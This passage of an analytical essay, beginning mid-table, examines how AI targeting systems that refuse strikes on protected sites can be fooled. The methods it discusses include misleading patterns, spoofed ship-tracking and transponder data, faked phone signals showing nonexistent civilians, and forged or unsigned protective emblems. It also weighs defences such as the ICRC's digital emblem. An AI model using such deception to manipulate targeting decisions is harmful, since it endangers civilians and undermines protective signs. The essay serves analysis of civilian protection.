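| A misleading pattern | 98.8 | Less than 0.1 |
| A real red cross | 99.9 | 1.7 |

If one frame is enough to make the weapon abort, it doesn't hit the hospital, but it almost never hits the tank either. If it aborts only when more than half the frames agree, the pattern hardly ever protects the tank, but the weapon hits the hospital about 98 times in 100. In practice, neighbouring frames resemble one another, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

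Researchers usually report how often a pattern works per image. Even a rate of 20 per cent may matter, depending on how the weapon combines the images. If frames disagree, a better-designed weapon might circle and look from another side, where a misleading pattern is likely to fail and a real emblem may be easier to read. This would require enough fuel and a target that does not move.

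## False transponder, ship-tracking and phone data

Software that estimates whether civilians are near a target may use data from other people's devices as well as sensors. An enemy may be able to falsify some of this device data from far away, whereas a pattern printed on a tank can mislead only sensors pointed at the tank. False data can make civilians appear where there are none, which may cause a refusal, and people who are there can be missed if their data is missing.

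### How a force infers that civilians are present

One method is pattern-of-life observation, which means watching a place for hours or days, usually by drone, to learn who comes and goes. Children walking to school suggest that families live nearby. But people can stage a scene, and frightened families may stay indoors.

A civil aircraft's transponder broadcasts an identity code and often the aircraft's position. Most large ships on international voyages must use the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed by radio and is meant to prevent collisions. A phone's connections to nearby towers reveal roughly where it is.

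| Signal | Does anything authenticate it? | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft transponder | No, the aircraft reports its own identity | Whether the identity belongs to that aircraft |
| AIS | No, the ship reports its own identity and position | Whether the ship is there, or exists |
| Mobile phone | Partly, because the network checks the subscriber's SIM card | Who has the phone, or how many people are nearby |
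| Encrypted military identification | Yes, by a coded reply | Whether an aircraft that gives no reply is hostile or civilian |

Copying an aircraft's identity requires no secret information. Modern Diplomacy's *China Masks Drone Flights in Suspected Taiwan Rehearsal* (2026) notes that aircraft addresses are public and that a transponder can be reprogrammed to send a different one. Armies can authenticate their own side but have no equivalent way to authenticate civilians. The signed digital markers covered in the next section are an attempt to provide this for protected sites.

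### False warship tracks, 2020–2021

In February 2021 nine Swedish Navy ships appeared in ship-tracking data as if they were on manoeuvres in the Baltic. The navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how analysts found a pattern in the false messages, searched a worldwide database for it, and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 warships, almost all American or European. For 15 of these ships they could compare a suspect track with a satellite image taken at the same time, and in every case the ship was missing from the image.

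On 18 and 19 June 2021, false tracks showed the British destroyer Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa for a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed both ships still in port. Four days later, Defender sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they fired warning shots. A false track at that moment could have given them an excuse to do something worse. Nobody has established who created the tracks, though Engadget reported that analysts thought Russia might have.

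Only shore stations, not satellites, appeared to receive the false positions. The analysts suspected that somebody had generated them with simulation software and fed them into the data that tracking services collect. They did not think this directly affected the signals that ships use to avoid each other. A headquarters relying on a commercial tracking service could therefore have seen a warship where a patrol boat on the scene would have seen none.

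### Military aircraft with borrowed identities

A large Chinese military drone made at least 23 flights from August 2025 while transmitting the registration numbers of other aircraft, according to a Reuters analysis carried by The Jerusalem Post. One number belonged to a Belarusian cargo plane and another to a British Typhoon fighter. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the real Belarusian plane was once in the air at the same time as the drone. UK Defence Journal said that a wrongly configured transponder might explain the British code. Such an error could account for one flight, but it is unlikely to account for 23 flights under several identities.

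China has accused the United States of doing the same. Lawfare describes reports that American aircraft used codes assigned to a Malaysian civilian plane and a Philippine airliner in September 2020. Liu wrote in the South China Morning Post that Beijing claimed at least 100 such cases that year. These accusations come mainly from a Chinese think tank and the Chinese government, so they are weaker evidence than flight data that outsiders have analysed.

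None of these flights is known to have ended in an attack. Like false emblems, though, they could make commanders doubt genuine signals.

### Iran Air 655, 1988

When the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 on 3 July 1988, the ship was receiving the airliner's genuine civilian signal. The airliner had taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a civil airway and transmitting a civilian code.

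The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and an operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment set to read signals from the airfield, so the code may have come from another aircraft there. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's computer showed it climbing. A sailor checked a list of commercial flights and missed this one. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, many of which were sent on a military frequency that it could not receive.

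The crew made its mistake without any enemy deception. Software that used the recorded altitude and the civilian code might well have refused to fire, which makes this one of the best cases for a system that can refuse. But if the software had also received the stray military code, it might have made the same mistake. Military aircraft can also transmit civilian codes, so the code alone did not prove that the aircraft was harmless. A rule against firing on any aircraft that transmits a civilian code would have saved 290 people, but it would also protect an armed drone using a cargo plane's identity.

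### Ships in the Strait of Hormuz, 2025–2026

Interference with satellite navigation was widespread before the war with Iran. Windward, a maritime data company, counted about 6,700 affected vessels worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. AFP's *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (2026) reported that about 1,000 ships in the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, roughly half of those in the area, lost their GPS positions at times in the first days of the war. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* described screens that showed tankers circling over dry land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant. In November, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reported that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

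Honest crews were broadcasting these false positions, because AIS transmits the position the ship's satellite receiver calculates. Monitors could catch the crudest errors. In March, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 015 JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) described a check that flagged several hundred merchant ships because they appeared to exceed 30 knots. Such a check would probably have missed the false warship tracks of 2021, because those tracks were plausible.

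Other crews changed their broadcasts deliberately. The Associated Press (2026) found that at least eight ships replaced their destination with messages such as "CHINA OWNER", apparently to make an attack less likely. An analyst told AFP that the message did not always mean the owner was Chinese (Al-Monitor, 2026). One ship crossed safely two days after adding it, but might have been safe without the message.

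An Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan, which probably does not exist, appeared on some tracking platforms on 22 November and by the next day seemed to have sailed past the American blockade. Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reported that it had no permanent ship number and no earlier voyages, and that several other databases did not list it. Euronews published *Tracker says Iranian tanker reported in Strait of Hormuz is fake* (2026) on the first day. The case is close to an invented civilian, though there is no report that it affected any weapon. A crew deciding whether to fire would have much less time to check a shipping register.

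Real ships had a reason to stop broadcasting on AIS. On 12 November, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 113 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) warned that Iranian attacks and radio challenges continued, "particularly for AIS-on vessels". Sharma's *Dark Transits in Hormuz* (2026) points out that radar and satellites can still detect a ship that stops broadcasting, though it becomes harder to identify. Software that treated silence as a sign of hostility would increase the risk to a tanker that had gone silent to avoid an Iranian attack.

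### Counting people by phone in Gaza

In October 2023 the Israeli military showed journalists a map that split Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each one by how much of its population had left. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the system behind the map reportedly tracked more than a million phones, and officers said it informed which actions they could take in an area and which weapons they could use. NZ Herald reported that estimates of civilian harm combined phone signals with software analysis of drone footage.

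People may still be in an area after their phones go silent. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes how Gaza's only power plant ran out of fuel on 11 October, after air strikes had already disrupted phone services. In its 2024 analysis, the organisation warned that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area held few civilians. It also found data that the military had apparently put online by mistake, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

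Two Israeli intelligence sources described such errors in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025). The army marked an area "green" if it estimated that no more than 20 per cent of the residents remained. Software then reduced the expected number of people in each house by the area's evacuation rate, so a house where 10 people had lived before the war might count as holding two. The sources said the army was killing families in homes it had recorded as empty or nearly empty. They were anonymous, but their account fits the weaknesses Human Rights Watch had identified.

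Even an accurate evacuation rate can give the wrong number for every house, because families tend to leave or stay together. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 houses each held 10 people and that 20 whole families stayed. Software that applied the 20% rate to every house would assign two people to each. The total of 200 would be right, but 80 houses would be empty and 20 would hold 10 people. A weapon that refused any strike expected to kill more than five civilians would refuse none of the 100 strikes, including 20 that could each kill 10. If half the phones of those who stayed had also run out of power, the same phone data would mean that 40 houses were full.

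These errors lead to false compliance. To provoke a refusal, an enemy would have to push the estimate up, which is hard when it is averaged over a whole area. Gaza had about 1.04 million active phone subscriptions before the war, or roughly 1,700 per block. Making it look as if 40 per cent of people remained in an average block, instead of 20 per cent, would take activity from about 340 more phones, and it would raise the estimate for a ten-person house only from two people to four. Estimates for individual buildings would protect real families better, but they would also be easier to falsify.

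### Civilians who do not exist

There is no public case of an AI system refusing an attack because an enemy had fed it false data showing civilians. Kwik describes a hypothetical in which the defenders of a military compound make an attacker's software detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on the roof.

Kwik leans against calling this human shielding because it endangers nobody. He compares it to spreading a rumour that civilians live in empty rooms beside an arms depot, which a naive attacker might believe without checking. The treaty's wording supports him, since it forbids using the presence or movements of civilians, and no civilians are present here. On this view, the trick is a ruse, like other false signals armies may lawfully send.

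Kwik accepts that there are reasonable opposing arguments but does not set them out. One is that faking the presence of civilians exploits the attacker's duty to spare them, just as gathering real civilians does. Another is that attackers who discover the trick may doubt evidence of real crowds afterwards. False data could also put a real family in immediate danger if it made their phones appear at the compound, because software might count them there and record their home as empty.

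Kwik's reading of the shielding rule still seems the better one, but he notes that a party using such countermeasures must take constant care to spare civilians. That duty would cover the family whose home now looked empty. If the defenders used the pause to kill the attackers, they might also commit perfidy, depending on whether the legal definition covers deceiving a machine.

It is also unclear whether the refusal would be false. Proportionality depends on expected harm. If a commander had the same false data and had taken feasible steps to check it, they could not lawfully order a strike that seemed likely to cause excessive deaths, even if the roof was actually empty. The software would then be right to refuse. The refusal would be false if the commander had better information, perhaps from a crew that had watched the roof all day and seen nobody.

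### Independent sources and shared feeds

Checking several sources makes deception harder, but the benefit depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a system uses three independent sources, namely phone data, drone video and reports from nearby soldiers. In this example, with invented figures, an enemy has a 30 per cent chance of making each source show civilians who are not there, and each source has an 80 per cent chance of detecting real ones.

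| Sources that must show civilians before the system refuses | Chance that invented civilians cause a refusal (%) | Chance that real civilians cause a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65.7 | 99.2 |
| At least two | 21.6 | 89.6 |
| All three | 2.7 | 51.2 |

Requiring all three sources to agree stops the deception almost every time, but the system then misses real civilians almost half the time. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise. But if two of the three sources turn out to be copies of one feed, that feed alone determines the result. Invented civilians then cause a refusal 30 per cent of the time instead of 21.6 per cent, and real civilians cause one only 80 per cent of the time instead of 89.6 per cent.

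Before the false warships, Global Fishing Watch's analysts had found simulated sailing races whose organisers fed invented positions into a public AIS site. Such sites' data goes on to other tracking services, so a force that bought data from two of them could see the same imaginary boat twice and take the second sighting as confirmation of the first. Todd Humphreys explains in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that one ship's false position in the strait could reach receivers along the coast and appear on many other ships' charts.

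Different kinds of data can also fail together. *New study uses digital data to monitor unprecedented population displacement in Gaza*, from Oxford's Department of Sociology, describes a method that combines Facebook data with satellite imagery, records of fighting and evacuation orders. Facebook and phone-tower counts would both fall in a blackout, so their agreement would be weak evidence that people had left. Satellite images do not depend on the phone network, or on the broadcasts that falsely showed warships.

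Software should therefore record where each source got its data and count copies only once. If phone data indicates 30 people in a building and a drone has seen nobody there all day, the sensible response is to look again, perhaps with a heat camera, before refusing or attacking.

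## Digital emblems and the cost of distrusting protective signs

A force that keeps losing targets to false signs can either get better at checking signs or stop trusting them. Distrust is tempting because of the compliance paradox, which White, Kwik and Velenczei describe in their article for the Lieber Institute. The more faithfully a system honours protective signs, the more an enemy gains by faking one.

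Human soldiers have the same problem, since a unit that has been ambushed by enemies showing a white flag will be slower to accept the next surrender. Software makes the problem worse because it applies its rules so consistently that an enemy can learn how it behaves by testing it. A trick that works on one drone will probably work on every other drone with the same software.

Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a launcher safe is worth 10 units to an enemy and faking a protective sign takes resources worth 1. If the attacker's weapons hold fire at 90 per cent of the signs they detect, the enemy's expected gain from the fake is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 units. If the attacker cuts that rate to 30 per cent, the gain falls to 2. But unless the weapons can tell real signs from false ones, the chance that they will strike a real hospital they are sent against rises from 10 to 70 per cent.

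The paradox explains why an attacker might ignore protective signs, but it doesn't excuse attacking hospitals. White, Kwik and Velenczei propose treating false signs meant to fool machines as perfidy, which might deter some cheats. The Red Cross is working on a sign that is hard to copy.

### How a digital emblem works

In 2020, the ICRC began its digital emblem project to let hospitals and aid organisations mark their computer systems as protected, so that military hackers leave them alone. In a post for the ICRC (2021), Felix Linker and David Basin, who worked on the design, warned that if showing the sign were as easy as printing a red cross, everyone would show it and the sign would soon mean nothing.

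Digital signatures are part of the solution. A signer keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. Anybody with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. But anyone can create a pair of keys, so a signature alone does not prove that the signer runs a hospital, and somebody else has to vouch for the key.

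The ICRC's preferred design is the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, describes a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. An authority, such as a government or a non-governmental organisation, confirms that an organisation is entitled to protection and signs an "endorsement" of its public key. The endorsement can limit which systems the organisation may mark and how long each marker may last.
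2. The organisation ties its main key to its web address with a certificate in a public log. It then cannot show different keys to different people, or later deny having used one.
3. The organisation writes and signs a marker, a short file that lists the internet addresses of the protected systems, a start date and an expiry date. An example in the specification lasts about 31 days.
4. Someone planning to attack a system looks up whether its address has a marker.
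5. The attacker's software checks the signatures, the expiry dates and whether the endorsement covers that address. It also checks whether a key that the attacker trusts signed the endorsement.
6. To withdraw a marker, the organisation stops publishing it and lets it expire. An authority that discovers misuse can refuse to renew its endorsement, and if a thief steals a key, the issuer of the certificate can revoke it.

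The lookup must not alert the marker's owner. Otherwise an army could put markers on its own systems to detect attackers, and no attacker would risk checking them. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft list of requirements, would allow a check that some parties can detect if the attacker is hidden in a large enough crowd. The domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, might provide that crowd because computers consult it constantly. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), a technical paper prompted by the ICRC's project, develops another approach, with a prototype and security proofs.

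This secrecy makes violations harder to prove. A prosecutor could show that a hospital's marker was available at the time of an attack, but only the attacker could have a record of whether it had read the marker. A force that logged its own checks would help later investigators, but might also create evidence against itself.

The hardest problem is deciding whose endorsements to trust. The ICRC does not want a central body to control the emblem. D'Cunha and Vignati, two of its advisers, argue that this lets the authority responsible for each user decide when and where to display it, as with painted crosses. But a government willing to hide military servers behind a hospital's address could also endorse a marker for them. An attacker that trusts only its own side's keys to guard against this would reject the markers on the enemy's real hospitals, which are the ones it is most likely to hit.

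An endorsement from a neutral country or a respected aid organisation would help, and ADEM allows several endorsements of the same key. In July 2026, SRF's *Digitales Rotes Kreuz* reported that the test phase still had to settle who would confirm that an organisation was humanitarian.

A valid signature also can't show what a system is being used for today. Under Linker's specification, organisations should mark only systems used solely for protected purposes, but an attacker can't check this from the marker. The signature makes cheating riskier, because a false marker would be lasting evidence of who issued it. Kwik and Wiese, in their article for the Lieber Institute, think AI agents defending a network would be extremely unlikely to fake such a sign.

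### The project's progress up to late 2026

In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which includes every state party to the Geneva Conventions, passed a resolution on digital threats. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* says the conference adopted it by consensus. The resolution encouraged the ICRC to keep consulting states about a digital emblem, but gave the emblem no legal force.

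Armed forces first tried the prototype in 2025 at Crossed Swords, an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre. About 240 people from 40 countries took part, some of them practising attacks. Dall and Hladky (2025), in *Exercise Crossed Swords*, list ADEM among the exercise's innovations but give no results. The most useful result would be how often the attackers checked for a marker. Linker (2026), in *The Digital Emblem*, writes that the whole project depends on attackers being willing to take the signal into account.

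The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. According to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group must produce a list of requirements, an architecture and a protocol, in that order. It planned a last call for comments on the requirements for November 2025, but in July 2026 the IETF still listed the requirements and all related documents as drafts.

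The ICRC presented its prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026. In November a conference in Wuzhen, China, chose the project as one of its outstanding cases, according to ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). An army could not yet rely on the emblem in a war, however. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reported that testing and refining the prototype would take several years. States would also have to add the emblem to the law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer.

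### Whether it could mark a building

In its present form, ADEM could not help a loitering munition decide whether a shed is a medical post, because it identifies a system by its internet address, which a camera cannot read from a roof. Fainchtein and colleagues define their general scheme broadly enough to include places and things, but when they discuss the red cross and the other emblems of the law of war, they describe only marking digital services.

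They also mention that a later version could put the marker on a chip, which would mark whatever it is attached to. The marker would be difficult to forge, but somebody could easily steal the chip from an ambulance and attach it to an ammunition lorry, where the signature would still be valid.

*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a sign for physical sites that weapons could detect with radar, heat cameras and ordinary cameras, and includes ways to authenticate the signal. It shows two almost identical British armoured vehicles, one used by engineers and the other by medics. Only small emblems distinguish the medical vehicle, and a weapon's camera could easily miss them in bad weather or at low resolution.

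Such a sign could address a weakness in Galliott and Scholz's weapon, which aborts if it detects a protected object that its planners did not expect. The weapon could then distinguish a real ambulance that arrived late from a red cross painted after launch. But a munition that had lost contact with its base would not learn if an authority revoked a marker while the munition was in flight.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), an earlier paper on the same idea, points out other weaknesses. A signal that halts weapons automatically would be more useful to a cheat than a painted cross, because a person who sees the cross can usually judge whether the site is really medical. An enemy could also jam the signal from a real hospital, leaving the hospital exposed to any weapon that relied on the signal.

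### What happens to hospitals without a marker

Suppose signed markers for buildings existed and worked well. In a hypothetical war zone, 125 sites display a protective sign, of which 100 are real and 25 are false. Then 60 of the real sites and one of the false ones obtain signed markers.

| Sites showing a sign | Real | False | Share that are real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites, before the markers | 100 | 25 | 80.0 |
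| Sites with a signed marker | 60 | 1 | 98.4 |
| Sites without one | 40 | 24 | 62.5 |

An attacker can now be almost certain that the signed sites are real. However, the 40 real sites without markers look less trustworthy than before, although nothing about them has changed. A system that refuses to attack any site it judges more than 70 per cent likely to be real would have spared all 125 sites before the markers were introduced. Afterwards, with the same threshold, it would attack all 64 unsigned sites, including the 40 real ones.

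A threshold of 0.70 is very high and would make sense only if wrongly sparing a target did more than twice as much harm as wrongly attacking a hospital. At a threshold of 0.40, the system would still spare the unsigned sites at first, but the danger grows as more real sites adopt the markers. Once 84 of the 100 real sites have them, only 16 of the 40 sites still unsigned are real, and the system would stop sparing unsigned sites.

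The poorest hospitals would probably be the last to get markers. Stéphane Duguin, who runs a foundation that helps organisations defend themselves against cyberattacks, told Swissinfo that nobody yet knows what the digital emblem will cost and that some organisations may be unable to afford or operate it. ADEM has a simpler marker for emergencies, but Linker strongly advises attackers not to accept one until they have confirmed its key in some other way.

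The law still protects the hospitals without emblems, because their protection comes from their medical work. An emblem only makes that protection visible. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, which supports the project, acknowledges that the digital version creates no new legal protections, so a hospital without one loses no protection. The conditions for attacking it would stay the same. A 62.5 per cent chance that a site is real is much more than the doubt needed to oblige attackers to presume civilian use.

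Hospitals may also have good reasons not to display a marker. Fainchtein and colleagues want organisations to be able to remove one if they think it attracts attacks. They also note that most humanitarian medical organisations prefer their own logos to the red cross, even when they could get permission to use it. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC is more optimistic. He told Swissinfo that when the red cross was adopted in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would become targets, but the opposite happened.

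The safest rule would let a marker add protection but never count its absence against a site. The system would still treat an unsigned red cross as 80 per cent likely to be real and make false refusals at the 24 unsigned false sites, so the markers would not stop provoked refusals by themselves. They would save time, because staff looking for false signs could concentrate on the 64 unsigned sites instead of all 125. But the one false site with a valid marker would be even better protected than before, so staff should still check some of the signed sites.

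### Attacks on sites whose coordinates were known

Aid organisations can already identify a building more simply by giving its coordinates to the armed forces nearby. A rocket crew cannot fake an entry on a list of these coordinates by painting an emblem. But as Hinck and colleagues point out, armed forces have attacked hospitals despite having their coordinates.

Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, had sent American forces the location of its trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, days before an American gunship attacked the hospital on 3 October 2015, killing 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft had taken off early without the no-strike list, and a failed data link prevented the crew from receiving it in flight. The targeting system pointed them to an open field, so they looked for a building that matched a verbal description of their intended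 target, and chose the hospital. A minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to headquarters, where staff had the list but did not notice the match.

Software could have checked those coordinates against the list almost instantly, which makes Kunduz one of the best arguments for AI that can refuse. But software on the aircraft would have lacked the list too. A gun that needed an up-to-date list to fire would have spared the hospital, but it would also have refused lawful orders whenever the data link failed, which an enemy could cause by jamming.

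In Syria, the United Nations gave the coordinates of hospitals and other civilian sites to Turkey, the US-led coalition and Russia, which was fighting alongside the Syrian government. The New York Times compiled a list of 182 such sites and reported in December 2019 that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April. It also found that aid groups had supplied some wrong locations. A UN inquiry examined a small number of attacks on sites that were on the UN's list or had UN support. In April 2020 it concluded that the Syrian government or its allies had "highly probably" carried out several of them, but it did not name Russia.

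Some aid workers feared that the list had helped the attackers choose targets. This is hard to prove, because a pilot can find a large hospital without a list. But the attacks show that reliable identification does not protect hospitals from a force willing to hit them. A signed marker would have the same limitation.

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones in Gaza struck three cars, one after another, belonging to the food charity World Central Kitchen, killing seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated its movements with the Israeli military, but the military's inquiry found that the details had not reached the people directing the strike. Those people thought they had seen gunmen with the aid convoy and wrongly concluded that Hamas fighters were in the cars. The charity's logo was on the roofs, but the military said the drone's camera could not pick it up at night.

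A sign that heat cameras can detect might have shown the crew whose cars they were, but not who was inside, and the crew might still have believed that fighters had taken the cars over. In both Kunduz and Gaza, part of the force had genuine information that the people firing lacked. Digital signatures prevent forgery, which was not the problem in either case. A better way to prevent such attacks would be to send every crew the current list and have software check the target against it just before firing.

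### What other defences cost real civilians

A force can also protect its AI against false signs by adding a second sensor, a human check or a delay, or by raising the refusal threshold.

| Defence | How it counters a false sign | Cost to real civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | It may expose a disguise that deceives only one kind of sensor | The system may dismiss a real painted emblem that the second sensor cannot detect |
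| Human check | A person can consider the wider situation | The person may have the same bad information, or override a correct refusal |
| Delay | Staff have time to look again | Little at the site itself, but people whom the target threatens stay in danger |
| Higher refusal threshold | Weak evidence of protection no longer stops an attack | Real sites with faded, hidden or unsigned emblems lose protection |

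The effect of adding a second sensor depends on what it detects. Hinck and colleagues describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that finds its own targets and attacks if two of three criteria match: shape, material and temperature. An armoured ambulance could match all three. Adding sensors of this kind makes the weapon better at identifying armoured vehicles, but doesn't help it determine whether a vehicle is a lawful target.

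Requiring a heat camera to confirm a painted red cross would be worse, because many real emblems would fail that check at night. A heat camera is more useful for detecting signs of military use, such as the exhaust of a launcher that has just fired from beside a supposed clinic. If it detects none, the system should still give the emblem full weight.

Human checks failed in Kunduz and Gaza, where people made the decisions throughout. A check is most useful when the person making it has information that the system lacks. In Kunduz, the charity telephoned an American officer about 12 minutes into the attack. By the military's account, headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. A telephone line to the hospital would be a good safeguard if the person answering it could stop the attack at once.

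Delaying a strike is usually the way to protect patients with the least military disadvantage, since a hospital will still be there in an hour. Against a mobile launcher, however, delay gives the side misusing the sign much of what it wanted, and the launcher's crew may use the time to fire on a town. A force can reduce this risk by watching the launcher and striking later if it leaves the protected site.

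A force in a hurry may choose to raise the refusal threshold first, because this defence requires no new equipment, staff or time. It also puts more real civilians at risk than any other defence. Few people would notice the change, since it is a single number in the software. Before making it, a force should test the new setting on images and records of real hospitals, including poorly marked ones, and count how many the system would no longer spare.
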